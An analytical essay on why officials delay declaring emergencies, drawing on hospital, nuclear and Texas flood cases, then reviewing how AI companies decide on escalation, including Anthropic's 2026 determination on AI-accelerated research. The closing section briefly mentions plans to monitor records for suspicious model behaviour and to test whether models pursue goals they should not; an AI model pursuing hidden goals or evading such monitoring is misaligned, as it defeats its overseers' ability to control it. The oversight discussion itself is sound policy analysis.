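The banking study has the advantage of measuring behaviour rather than asking people about their motives. But no rule required banks to borrow under particular conditions, so they had no criteria to ignore. Banks could also borrow elsewhere at a higher price, whereas a shift manager who doesn't want to declare an emergency can't get the same response another way. The premium therefore shows that people will pay to avoid looking weak, but it can't be used to estimate how many minutes a declaration at a power plant would be delayed.

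### Six reasons for waiting

Several motives can produce the same late declaration. It is worth separating them because a measure that relieves one may leave the others alone.

Declaring an emergency carries a **stigma**, even when the alarm is right. A bank that borrows looks weak whether or not it needed the money. *We Don't Want to Cry Wolf* reports that nurses feared their peers would judge their skills if they called the team.

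**Fear of blame for a false alarm** would disappear if disaster were certain, whereas stigma could still make the declarer hesitate. The same nurses showed this fear when they worried about calling for a "silly" reason. In interviews with 12 nurses for *Hospital system barriers to rapid response team activation* (2015), having to justify the call was the strongest constraint. A nurse interviewed for *Nurses' Communication of Their Critical Thinking, Clinical Reasoning and Clinical Judgement* said that colleagues who are not listened to at one emergency call won't make another.

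**The harm a response might do** can hold back even a declarer who doesn't care about reputation. During the 2017 wildfires in Sonoma County, California, officials sent no federal phone alerts, partly because they feared that people outside the evacuation area would get them and clog the roads, according to the investigative newsroom ProPublica. The fear was reasonable, but about two dozen people died, and the sheriff later said officials should have used every tool they had. WHO committees' worry about travel bans is another example.

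**Hope that the problem will pass** may be the most common reason, at least among those people admit to. In one of the studies Difonzo reviewed, 51.8% of missed calls happened because staff at the bedside believed they had the situation under control. Reactor operators who wait to see whether a repair works have the same hope. People can have this hope without a selfish motive, so it fits the pilots better than concern for reputation does.

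**Deference to seniors** delays the call when junior staff seek approval first. In surveys covered by Difonzo's review, 72% of nurses in one hospital system would call the ward doctor before the emergency team, and 75.9% of Canadian nurses would alert the responsible physician first. But deference can't be the whole explanation, because in another study doctors made 29.2% of their calls late, compared with 17.6% for nurses, even though the doctors had fewer people above them to ask.

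**Unclear criteria** leave people unsure whether they are supposed to declare an emergency. *Why do healthcare professionals fail to escalate* found that staff in some studies had no clear policy, and in others did not know the policy. In Adelaide, though, the instructions were printed on the chart, and staff made no call for 40% of the readings in the top tier.

The evidence so far is not enough to rank these causes. The percentages come from different surveys with different questions, and some motives are easier to admit than others. Only 15.4% of the Canadian nurses mentioned fear of criticism, yet fear comes up repeatedly in long interviews with nurses. Someone who says that a patient was under control may also have been afraid of looking foolish, and may not know which mattered more.

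### A declarer who waits for 20%

Some of this reluctance would make sense even for a calm, well-informed decision-maker, because the person declaring and the public have different things to lose. Suppose declaring causes a loss C and would prevent a loss L if disaster struck. If the chance of disaster is p, the expected loss from waiting is p × L. Declaring is worthwhile when p × L is greater than C, or equivalently when p is greater than C / L.

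If declaring an emergency does society 1 unit of harm and prevents 100 units when disaster strikes, society should want a declaration whenever the chance of disaster is above 1%. But suppose the person deciding would suffer 2 units of personal harm from declaring, through paperwork, awkward questions and lost standing, and would avoid 10 units if disaster struck. That person's threshold would be 2 divided by 10, or 20%. The two calculations can use different units because only the ratio within each one matters.

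When the chance of disaster is between 1% and 20%, society is better off with a declaration, but the declarer prefers to wait. At 10%, for example, society loses 1 if the declarer acts and an average of 10 if the declarer waits. The declarer waits because declaring means a certain loss of 2, while waiting means an average loss of 1.

The gap can cause a long delay. If the chance of disaster starts at 1% and doubles every ten minutes, it takes about 43 minutes to reach 20%. Throughout that time, the declarer is acting sensibly by their own calculation.

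The arithmetic also explains why false alarms cause so much trouble. If someone declares when the chance is just above 1%, about 99 declarations in 100 will come to nothing. Anyone who judges the declarations by their outcomes will count those 99 as mistakes, even though the declarer did what society should want. Being blamed for them gives the declarer more to lose by declaring, which raises the declarer's threshold.

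The model assumes that a declaration averts the entire loss. If it averts only half, society's threshold doubles to 2%. The model also leaves out the option to wait. A second reading a few minutes later may settle the matter, and waiting for it can be worth the risk if the danger grows slowly. False alarms may also make responders slower next time, so the true cost to society of declaring can be higher than 1.

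The weakest part of the model is its picture of the person declaring. Most nurses care whether the patient lives, apart from any effect on their careers. The pilots stood to lose their own lives, so under the model they should have declared at the slightest danger. They didn't, which suggests that they misjudged the odds or thought they had made themselves understood. Nurses and pilots also don't know p to within a few percentage points. Written criteria spare them from estimating it, and make waiting riskier for them personally because they can be blamed for ignoring a recorded reading.

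The model also assumes that a declarer is awake and paying attention.

### Kerr County: reluctance or absence

Before dawn on 4 July 2025, the Guadalupe River flooded Kerr County, Texas, and killed more than 100 people there, including 27 campers and counsellors at Camp Mystic. Local warnings came hours late. The three people who mattered most for those warnings were Rob Kelly, the county judge, an elected executive who headed emergency management; William Thomas, the emergency management coordinator; and Larry Leitha, the sheriff. The county's disaster plan gave Leitha the primary duty to warn residents, according to The Texas Tribune's *Kerr County officials failed to follow certain aspects of disaster plan* (2025).

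Under that plan, officials could start informing the public and evacuating low-lying areas once a flash flood warning was in effect. The National Weather Service issued one at 1:14 a.m. The rest of the timeline comes mostly from testimony to state legislators, as reported by The Texas Tribune (2025).

| Time, 4 July 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:14 a.m. | The weather service issues a flash flood warning |
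| 3:30 | Water covers roads, and a family on a roof asks for an air rescue |
| 3:57 | A caller from Camp Mystic asks for evacuation |
| 4:03 | The weather service issues a flash flood emergency, its most serious alert |
| 4:20 | A chief deputy contacts the sheriff |
| 4:22 | A volunteer fire chief asks for a CodeRED alert, which goes to phones signed up for local warnings |
| 4:23 | A sergeant approves it |
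| 5:01 or 5:34 | The first alert goes out |
| About 5:30 | The coordinator wakes up |

All three officials were asleep when the flooding began. Kelly was at a house near Austin and woke between 5 and 6 a.m. Thomas was ill at home and had missed two state emergency calls the day before.

Leitha testified that the first alert went out at 5:01, but KSAT's *One month after Hill Country flooding* (2025) found no record of any before 5:34. Nobody asked for an alert until more than three hours after the flash flood warning. The decision to send one then took a minute, and sending it took at least another 38 minutes.

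Early reports suggested that the approval step caused the delay. Rosenfeld, Kofsky and Romero (2025), in *Kerr County officials waited 90 minutes to send emergency alert after requested*, reported from the radio recordings that a dispatcher had told the firefighter to stand by because a supervisor had to approve the alert. If the sheriff's account is right, approval took very little time. In Texas Public Radio's *Kerr County officials confirm 40-min lag in response on July 4* (2025), officials said the dispatchers were overwhelmed. Two were on duty, answering calls from people in the water.

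Reluctance in the usual sense explains little here, since the one person known to have received a request agreed at once. Absence explains more. A sergeant who could approve an alert was evidently available at 4:23, and perhaps earlier, but nobody awake seems to have had the job of watching the warnings and asking for an alert.

Some of the evidence is consistent with officials holding back. Thomas told legislators that the forecasts had looked much like earlier ones that came to nothing, and Leitha said he had gone to bed without worrying about the weather. This resembles the hope that a problem will pass, although both men formed their views before the rain arrived. Once awake, Thomas chose not to send an alert through the federal system, which reaches most phones in a chosen area without anyone having to sign up. He made that decision after the worst had already happened at the camps.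 ProPublica reports that he thought the weather service's alerts, more than a dozen by then, were enough, but those alerts could not tell people on a particular stretch of river where to go.

In neighbouring Kendall County, the coordinator was up at midnight with what the county's judge called an "uneasy feeling", stayed in touch with the sheriff's office, and opened the emergency centre at 4 a.m. A state official had specifically told that coordinator to watch for heavy rain overnight, so temperament alone does not explain the difference between the counties.

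Reluctance played a larger part in some other disasters. ProPublica identified at least 15 major disasters since 2016 in which officials in the worst-hit places sent no federal phone alerts or sent them too late. Jeff Howell, who managed emergencies in Yancey County, North Carolina, hesitated to send one before Hurricane Helene in 2024 because an earlier alert had reached phones in the next county and he had received an angry call about it. Eleven people died in Yancey County. But nine of the 11 completed disaster reviews named poor training or planning as a key problem. A year after the flood, Texas still did not require training for all its local emergency coordinators (Foxhall, 2026, *Texas doesn’t require training for all emergency coordinators*).

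Kerr County flooded again in July 2026, with Kelly and Leitha still in office. This time the county began sending phone alerts at 1:36 a.m. and sent 59 before activating its new sirens, according to The Kerr County Lead's *Officials* (2026). One person died. The two floods are hard to compare because, in 2026, neighbouring areas had been flooding for two days and the state had already moved rescuers into place. Still, officials had set up a command post beforehand, and someone woke Kelly at about 1:30. He formally declared a disaster at 3:30, almost two hours after the alerts began.

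## Reducing reluctance without causing needless alarms

When the river rose again in July 2026, Kerr County had a command post ready and someone to wake the county judge. Those arrangements help when officials are asleep, but they would do little for a nurse at the bedside who dreads having to justify a call. The table lists six remedies, the causes they address, and the problems each can create.

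| Remedy | Causes it addresses | Trouble it can bring |
|---|---|---|
| A cheap lowest tier | Harm from the response, stigma | So many declarations that nobody reacts |
| Several people able to declare alone | Absence, deference to seniors | The most nervous person decides |
| Mandatory criteria or automatic calls | Hope that the problem will pass, unclear criteria | Calls about faulty or trivial readings |
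| Protection from blame for honest false alarms | Fear of blame | Careless declarations |
| Review of non-declarations | Hope, one-sided blame | Defensive over-declaring |
| Notification that bypasses management | Deference, conflicts of interest | Declarers who leave it to others |

### Cheaper tiers and more declarers

If the lowest tier only puts a few people on standby, declaring it causes little disruption, so it is worth doing at a lower chance of disaster. But that alone does not seem to be enough to get people to declare it. In Adelaide, the lowest tier meant calling a senior ward nurse, and staff skipped it more often than any other tier.

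The Adelaide staff may have stopped reacting because the lowest tier applied so often, at about eight readings per patient. Before adding a low tier, planners should estimate how often its criteria will be met.

Letting any of several people declare an emergency on their own authority mainly helps when the person who usually declares is absent. Suppose each of three people would overlook 30% of real emergencies and wrongly declare in 2% of harmless events. If they judge independently, all three would overlook only 2.7% of real emergencies, but at least one would declare in 5.9% of harmless events. In practice they watch the same gauges and talk to each other, so there would be a smaller drop in missed emergencies and a smaller rise in false alarms. Sharing the authority is worthwhile where a false alarm does little harm, but not where it would cause a town to be evacuated.

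Even with permission to declare an emergency, many nurses would still defer to the ward doctor and call them first. Permission also does not oblige anyone to act. In Kerr County, a sergeant could approve an alert in a minute, but nobody was responsible for requesting one.

### Taking the choice away

Mandatory criteria give a hesitant declarer a rule to cite. But staff in the MERIT trial hospitals, and staff using the Adelaide charts, often made no call despite having written criteria. If nobody enforces a mandatory criterion, staff can treat it as advice.

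A further step is to have software place the calls automatically. If it had placed every call the chart required in Adelaide, there would have been at most 66 more calls to the emergency team and 1,322 more to senior ward nurses. The increase could have been smaller, because one call could cover several readings. It therefore makes sense to automate the top tier first and leave the lowest to people.

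A milder version would place the call after five minutes unless a named person cancels it and records why. A nurse who thinks the patient is fine could still cancel the call, but if nobody did anything, the team would come. This should counter both hope and deference, though the hospital studies described earlier did not test it.

### Blame for declaring and blame for waiting

Protecting declarers from blame reduces the personal harm a false alarm does them. In the earlier example, the declarer waited until the chance of disaster reached 20%. If protection halves that harm, the declarer acts at 10%, which in that example comes ten minutes sooner. For the declarer to act at society's threshold of 1%, the harm would have to fall to a twentieth of its original level.

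No policy is likely to fully protect the reputation of someone who declares an emergency, because it cannot stop colleagues from forming an opinion. The Federal Reserve kept borrowers' names secret, and banks still paid more to borrow elsewhere than use its discount window. Formal protection is still easy to offer. It should cover anyone who reasonably believed, on the information available then, that the facts met the criteria, but not a manager who knew that the gauge was broken.

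Organisations can also discourage staff from waiting by reviewing missed declarations. These are harder to investigate than false alarms, which everyone sees, because they may leave only a log entry. If managers review only declarations, staff learn that they can avoid scrutiny by not declaring. A fairer approach is to search the records for events that met a criterion and ask the same questions about each one, whether or not anyone declared.

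The NRC, the U.S. nuclear regulator, checks whether plants declare emergencies when they should. Between 2000 and 2009, it identified 13 real events in which a plant declared an emergency too late or not at all, and it issued findings and violations. Reviews can evidently uncover these failures, but it is less clear whether they prevent them. The 13 events happened at plants that knew the NRC was checking, and nobody knows how many there would have been without the reviews.

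Notification that bypasses management sends the facts to an outside authority when a reading meets a criterion, even if nobody has declared an emergency. At Oyster Creek, a data link that turned on automatically at the Alert threshold would have let someone at the NRC ask what was happening.

The closest thing to a test of a bypass is Kerr County in 2025. The National Weather Service sent alerts without needing the county's approval, and the county's emergency coordinator took them as a reason not to send his own. A rule that allows a bypass should therefore state that the official who declares emergencies is still responsible for doing so.

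None of this evidence measures how much a remedy shortens delay. It shows more clearly that some partial measures are inadequate, such as setting criteria without enforcing them or permitting a declaration without requiring one.

### Drills in which the emergency always gets worse

US nuclear plants hold a large emergency exercise every two years. NRC inspectors watch the plant's staff, and FEMA evaluates the state and local agencies. The companies that run the plants wrote the scenarios with the state and local agencies so that evaluators could see everyone perform each important function.

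By 2011 this had made the exercises predictable. In almost all of them, according to the NRC, the emergency escalated through the tiers in order. The staff were not allowed to bring the accident under control before radioactive material escaped. The release began after the plant declared a General Emergency and ended before the exercise did. That timing was improbable for a real accident, as was the usual temporary containment failure.

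The NRC worried that these exercises were preparing people for accidents unlike the ones they might face. A crew used to this script may expect an Unusual Event before an Alert, with plenty of time between them. A real accident can begin at a high tier, or stop at a low one because someone repaired a pump. The script also removes the hardest part of the decision, which is judging whether to declare. If every exercise ends in a General Emergency, a crew that declared at every opportunity would do well.

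In 2006 the NRC's commissioners told their staff to work with the Department of Homeland Security to develop more varied exercise scenarios, including some with little or no radioactive release. The 2011 rule required this variety because the NRC could not make plants keep up voluntary improvements. It also added scenarios in which the plant is attacked and staff may face fires, locked doors and areas that guards have not yet secured.

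A drill that tests the decision to declare has to include cases in which declaring is wrong. It helps to pair each with a case that starts the same way but requires a declaration, because the crew then has to check the reading and apply the criterion. In one invented pair, a cooling-water reading on the simulator falls below the Alert threshold at 02:00. In version A, a second gauge shows the same drop at 02:03, an engineer promises a repair within ten minutes, and the water recovers at 02:12. The crew should declare at about 02:03, and they fail if they wait for the repair, even though the problem went away. In version B, the second gauge reads normal at 02:03 and a technician finds that the first one is broken, so the crew should not declare.

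The mix of drills also matters. A planner might build a set of ten with four that meet no criterion, three that stop at one of the two lowest tiers, two that begin at a Site Area Emergency, and one that climbs in order. A crew that always declares would fail four of these, and a crew that insists on starting at the lowest tier would fail two.

Some drills should also test the social difficulties of declaring an emergency. For example, the usual declarer could be unreachable, or a senior manager could call and suggest waiting another ten minutes. The declarer should actually call the county's duty officer, because waking a stranger is part of what people dread. Evaluators should time the crew from when the reading appears and not announce which simulator session contains the test.

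Even a good drill doesn't reproduce the fear of real consequences, so it can show whether people recognise a criterion and stand up to a manager, but not how they would act if reporters were at the gate.

### Whether false alarms make people stop listening

The usual argument against declaring emergencies too readily is that people stop responding. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes Carnation, a small town in Washington State that has had repeated false alarms. One resident said that next time she would wait to find out whether the alarm was real. Each time the alarm sounded, the mayor drove to the evacuation site and found that nobody was coming.

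Research is divided on whether false alarms make people less likely to act on warnings, and most of it concerns tornado warnings in the United States. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter analysed more than 20,000 tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 and found more deaths and injuries in places where a larger share of warnings had been false. Joseph Trainor and colleagues interviewed residents by telephone and found that people in such places took less protective action. But residents did not seem to know how high their local rate was, which makes lost trust an odd explanation, and something else about those places may matter. A survey by Lim and colleagues found that the actual rate had no effect, and that people who thought false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter. In an experiment by LeClerc and Joslyn, participants decided whether to salt icy roads, and false alarms made very little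 difference to whether they followed the forecast.

Kotani, Ogawa and Matsushima (2025), in *Does the Performance of a Flood Early Warning System Affect Casualties*, studied the 2018 floods in western Japan. Across 127 municipalities, a higher share of false alarms was associated with more deaths and injuries and greater property losses, after allowing for the flooded area, population and age. They found no such association for missed floods.

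The result is weaker than the sample of 127 municipalities suggests. The researchers had false-alarm figures for only four prefectures and applied each prefecture's figure to all its municipalities, so any other difference between the prefectures could have produced the pattern. The figures also came from the 2018 floods themselves, so the researchers had to assume that earlier warnings had been about as accurate.

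A computer model explores what would follow if false alarms did reduce trust. Sawada, Kanai and Kotani (2022), in *Impact of cry wolf effects on social preparedness*, simulated 1,000 years of floods and warnings in an imaginary community. Its preparedness P depends on its memory of past floods M and its trust in warnings T:

P = 0.5 × M + 0.5 × T

Memory, trust and preparedness all run from 0 to 1. Floods refresh the memory, which otherwise halves every 25 years. Correct warnings raise trust, while false alarms and missed floods lower it. In the main runs, each of these outcomes changes trust by 0.1, so three false alarms in a row cut preparedness by 0.15. A better-prepared community suffers less damage in a flood it was warned about.

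In one simulation run, a string of false alarms worsened a flood more than ten years later, even though the warning for that flood was correct. When the researchers left trust out and assumed that responding to a warning cost nothing, the best policy was to warn at the slightest chance of a flood. When they included trust, forecasters did better by waiting for stronger evidence. Trust mattered most where levees made floods rare, because people there had little memory of floods to guide them.

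Sawada and colleagues assumed that false alarms reduce trust, so their model cannot be used as evidence that they do. They also gave memory and trust equal weight because nobody has measured which matters more. If the assumption about false alarms is right, though, nuclear accidents probably resemble the floods behind high levees, since almost no one living near a plant has experienced a nuclear accident.

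Frequent warnings may also discourage people from leaving when no warning is issued. In an experiment by Oikawa and Katada, described by Kotani and colleagues, frequent evacuation advice got more people to leave at first, but the effect wore off. People who had grown used to such advice also took its absence as a reason to stay.

False alarms can be reduced without missing more emergencies. Between 2012 and 2017, Japan's flood forecasters cut the share of warnings that were false from 83% to 59%, partly by introducing better rainfall criteria. The share of floods they missed also fell, from 20% to 5%. Improving the criteria is a better way to reduce over-declaration than telling declarers to be more careful.

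The research does not justify holding back a declaration when the facts meet the criteria. It also concerns public warnings, and a low emergency level that only calls in engineers does not warn the public, so false alarms at that level would not make people distrust later warnings. The engineers may tire of being called in, though.

### When the response does the harm

A declaration can also harm people who follow instructions. In June 2020, Thomas McKenna petitioned the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to ensure that protective actions in a General Emergency would probably do more good than harm. According to the NRC's *Public Protective Actions During a General Emergency* (2025), he estimated that evacuation after a General Emergency might cause 12 times more deaths than the radiation, and 15 times more among elderly residents of care homes. He also estimated that relocating people because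 of a projected radiation dose causes 24 to 600 times as many deaths as it prevents.

In July 2025, the NRC agreed to consider the petition in its rulemaking. It did not endorse McKenna's figures, which it thought were hard to estimate precisely, and it rejected his claim that its guidance would lead to excess evacuations. Its earlier studies had found that evacuations save lives, but they had not examined the effects of long displacement. A 2021 study for the NRC examined those effects and supported the view that long displacement kills some vulnerable people and may cause more deaths than the radiation would.

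Opponents of the petition wanted more evacuation planning and feared that the change would weaken public protection and treat the industry too leniently. The NRC replied that weighing both risks would not change the industry's liability or the purpose of emergency planning.

The danger McKenna describes comes mainly from keeping people away from home, which a declaration alone does not do. His argument therefore supports separating the decision to declare an emergency from the decision to evacuate more than it supports declaring less often. The two are least separate at the highest level, General Emergency, because authorities now usually start protective actions near a plant as soon as it declares one. A shift manager who expects a declaration to lead to the evacuation of local nursing homes has an understandable reason to hesitate. The NRC's July 2026 proposal would keep automatic, prompt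 evacuation for the most severe events and encourage officials to base their decisions in other events on actual conditions.

Officials may have more time to decide whether to evacuate than the rules assume. The fifteen-minute limit for notifying them rests partly on a 1975 study in which a release could begin within half an hour, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission says newer analyses probably no longer support that. The extra time is a reason to think longer about evacuating, but officials can use it only if they know there is an emergency, so it is a poor reason to delay declaring one.

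### Lowering a tier

Officials often have to raise a tier within minutes and on poor information, but lowering one is seldom as urgent. The facts are clearer by then, and another hour of readiness usually does little harm, while stopping too early could send repair crews home before the danger is over. A slower, more senior body can therefore reasonably decide when to lower the tier. The original declarer is also badly placed to decide, because they may want to end the alarm quickly out of embarrassment or, if criticized, keep it going to prove a point.

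US plants partly do this. The company ends the General Emergency, but outside authorities decide when to lift protective actions for the public. By then, senior managers have normally taken over from the shift manager.

People may avoid declaring a tier if it is too hard to lower afterwards. Suppose a tier does 1 unit of harm to society each day it lasts and would prevent a loss of 100 units. If it will last two days, declaring it is worthwhile once the chance of disaster exceeds 2%, but if it will last thirty days, the chance must exceed 30%. A slow step-down can therefore lead even someone who weighs both harms fairly to wait.

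The United States had a tier of this kind in its Homeland Security Advisory System, introduced in March 2002. The system's colour-coded terrorism alerts ran from green through blue, yellow and orange to red. Officials raised the national level to orange several times and brought it back to yellow, but in nine years they never lowered it to blue or green, so the two lowest tiers were useless in practice. An official who lowered it that far would have received little credit, and heavy blame if an attack had followed.

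The alert level for air travel went to orange in August 2006 and stayed there until the system ended in 2011. When a passenger tried to blow up an airliner over Detroit on Christmas Day 2009, officials could have used the colour to give travellers a new warning only by raising it to red. The difficulty of lowering a level may also have made officials slower to raise one, but this is harder to establish because the public never saw the alerts they decided against.

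The system that replaced the colour-coded alerts puts an end date on each alert, so officials have to decide whether to continue it. End dates are a sensible default for most tiers, though renewal can become a habit, as the twelve-year polio emergency suggests. Officials who renew a tier should have to state which criteria the situation still meets. Whoever declares an emergency level also needs a quick way to withdraw an obvious mistake, such as an alarm caused by a broken gauge, without waiting for a committee.

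### A checklist for an existing rule

- At three in the morning, who is awake, has the job of watching for the criteria, and can declare without asking anyone?
- Does the clock start when the information arrives, or only when someone senior hears about it?
- What does the lowest tier cost, and how often will its criteria be met?
- If nobody acts on a top-tier reading, does a call go out anyway?
- Can the facts reach an outside authority without a manager's approval?
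- What happened to the last person who raised a false alarm in good faith? (Ask the staff as well as reading the policy.)
- Does anyone look for events that met the criteria but led to no declaration?
- Does declaring force an evacuation or another harmful response, or does someone decide that separately?
- Do the drills include cases where the right answer is not to declare, and cases that start at a high tier?
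- Who can lower the tier, and does it lapse if nobody renews it?

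## How AI companies and governments decide on escalation now

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a policy on capability thresholds that lets executives or committees decide when a model has reached one. It is much less settled who should decide whether to escalate, and how fast, during an incident in which a model does something dangerous.

### Who decides inside the companies

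Anthropic often revises its Responsible Scaling Policy. The current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July (Anthropic, 2026). Under the 2024 version, staff sent a report on each new model's abilities to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, and those two decided whether the model was far enough below the thresholds.

Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees Anthropic alongside its board, has been able to request an outside review of the company's risk reports. It also approves the choice of reviewers and gets regular briefings (Anthropic (2026)). According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the board and the Trust must both approve if Anthropic wants to go ahead partly because a model's marginal risk is low, meaning that the model adds little to the danger from competitors' models. However, the AI commentator Mowshowitz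 (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the company's stock market filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) described in May as still the foundation of its approach. Under the April 2025 edition, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, and the board can reverse it. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework sets alert thresholds for its early-warning tests. When a model reaches a threshold, one or more of Google's internal governance councils approve the response plan.

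| | Anthropic | OpenAI (April 2025 edition) | Google DeepMind (February 2025 edition) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (2024 version) | Chief executive or a delegate | Google governance councils, which approve the response |
| Who advises | Internal testers and outside reviewers | Safety Advisory Group | Staff who run the early-warning tests |
| Who can overrule | Board and Trust, where marginal risk is part of the case | Board | No separate body named |
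| Time limit for deciding | None | None, but urgent risks can go on a fast track | None |

The lack of time limits is reasonable for most capability thresholds, since rushed testing can miss what a model can do. Anthropic once had a deadline for testing. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after the three-month limit, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushing.

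Risk reports also follow a schedule, but it is slow. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), and each covers events up to about a month before publication. If a model crossed a threshold the day after one report's coverage ended, the next scheduled report might not appear for seven months. The company can publish sooner, as it did in November.

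### Anthropic's August report

Anthropic had for some time found it hard to apply its disputed threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In February 2026 it concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the version then in force, but said that ruling out a crossing was getting harder and depended on more subjective assessments than it would have liked.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed that month's risk report and agreed that the risk was very low. But METR (2026) did not think the report's evidence established this. Part of the evidence was a staff survey, which METR criticised for its small sample and coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

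*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the policy now has two ways to meet the threshold. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling in the pace of progress across models, so that one year brings as much improvement as two would have at the baseline rate. The doubling counts only if AI's contribution to research plausibly explains a substantial part of it and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

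The doubling is hard to judge because Anthropic compares its pace of progress with two baselines. One is the pace it would expect without much help from AI, and the other is the fastest sustained pace it achieved without such help. If these were 10 and 12 points a year on some index of ability, a year with 21 points of progress would be more than double the first but less than double the second.

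Staff productivity is a separate matter, and Anthropic clarified in April that the threshold does not measure it. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, estimated how far apart the two could be in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Progress in AI comes from better methods and more computing power. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, doubling the overall pace requires methods to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple model, which treats these as equally important, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in methods:

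(2 to 3)² = 4 to 9 times

She raised this to roughly ten times because easy ideas run out faster when research speeds up. Anthropic staff gave METR a similar figure, saying that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated these answers, which came from informal polls where people voted with emoji, as very loose evidence.

Anthropic published its August 2026 *Risk Report* on 14 August, covering the period up to 15 July. In the public version, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR also read the private version, which was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still found a true figure above two plausible.

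### November: the review and the determination

METR worked on the question from 12 August to 29 October. It saw internal training data and test scores for unreleased models, and it interviewed researchers. It published two documents on 5 November.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that the company had crossed its early-warning threshold by 15 July. Anthropic's private figures implied an acceleration of 1.97 times, and METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two". The review reported that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then.

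The other document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), covered the situation three months later. Most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times. The main benchmark analysis gave 1.9 times, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable assumptions about task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR attributed about 80% of the increase to AI, with a good deal of uncertainty.

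Anthropic was also revising the prospectus for its stock market flotation during these weeks, and the passage on this threshold changed twice.

| Date, 2026 | Source | Position on the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Anthropic's public risk report | Acceleration below two as of 15 July |
| 26 October | Anthropic's first filing | The company might recognise a significant acceleration only afterwards |
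| 2 November | First amendment | It "may imminently meet" the threshold, and had in the past recognised an acceleration only afterwards |
| 5 November | METR's review | Plausibly crossed by 15 July |
| 6 November | Cotra's personal view | Already crossed, judging by METR's report |
| 9 November | Anthropic's document on Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
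| 10 November | Second amendment | Met, on the basis of expected models and the overall rate of progress |

Most of these statements are compatible. The document on Mythos 5.2 is about a single model, the August report is about acceleration up to July, and the second amendment is about where the company expects its research to go. The policy allows Anthropic to declare the threshold met when it observes or expects a doubling, so the November determination is not an admission that METR was right about July.

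The disagreement is about how Anthropic described a borderline result. "Below two" was a defensible classification for July, since the estimate was below two and most of the people who had seen the evidence leaned the same way. But it gave readers little idea of how close the estimate was to two. METR's objection seems right on this point, because someone deciding whether to prepare for the threshold would want to know that.

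At Oyster Creek, the plant's criterion was a number that an inspector could check months later. Anthropic's criterion also includes a number, but the measurement ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analyst's assumptions, so most of the decision is still a matter of judgment. The criterion also allows for expectations, much like the nuclear industry's advice to declare an emergency when conditions are about to cross a threshold. This is useful because benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them, but it makes the decision harder to check because a forecast provides no instrument reading to review later.

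Outsiders can check even less because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic told METR that the redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check. METR kept control of its conclusions and could disclose where redactions mattered, but it noted that readers had to rely on its judgment much more than would be ideal. When METR reviewed another part of the August report earlier, Anthropic could have vetoed the entire review but redacted nothing (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*).

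We can't tell whether the November determination was late, because the policy doesn't define the point from which to measure a delay. If Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, at least 118 days passed before it said so. If the threshold was met only when Anthropic came to expect a doubling, there may have been hardly any delay.

### What the determination set off

Declaring a nuclear emergency sends particular people to particular posts, whereas on 10 November Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting its threshold and promised further reports. Its policy does include plans for this stage. Anthropic intends to record all critical AI development work and have AI search the records for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also plans more security research and systematic tests of whether its models are pursuing goals they should not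 have. The policy contains stricter recommendations for the whole industry, but the company does not commit to following them on its own.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The company's policy lets it pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, so a decision like this does not need a threshold.

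Companies can also change the thresholds. Anthropic updated its wording on automated research between the February and August reports. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz), a review of the August report, finds the new wording harder to follow but acceptable. Mowshowitz expects companies to change or work around a threshold that a model crosses in some technical, apparently harmless way, and to act on obvious dangers that no threshold covers. He would prefer them to honour a threshold even when it seems not to matter, because that is the purpose of committing in advance. But he sees the case for some flexibility, since a company that can never relax a rule will avoid writing strict ones.

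### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI's models quickly reached its thresholds for hacking ability. In February 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that GPT-5.3-Codex was the company's first model rated "high" risk for cybersecurity, according to Fortune (2026). By August OpenAI was dealing with the "critical" level above it.

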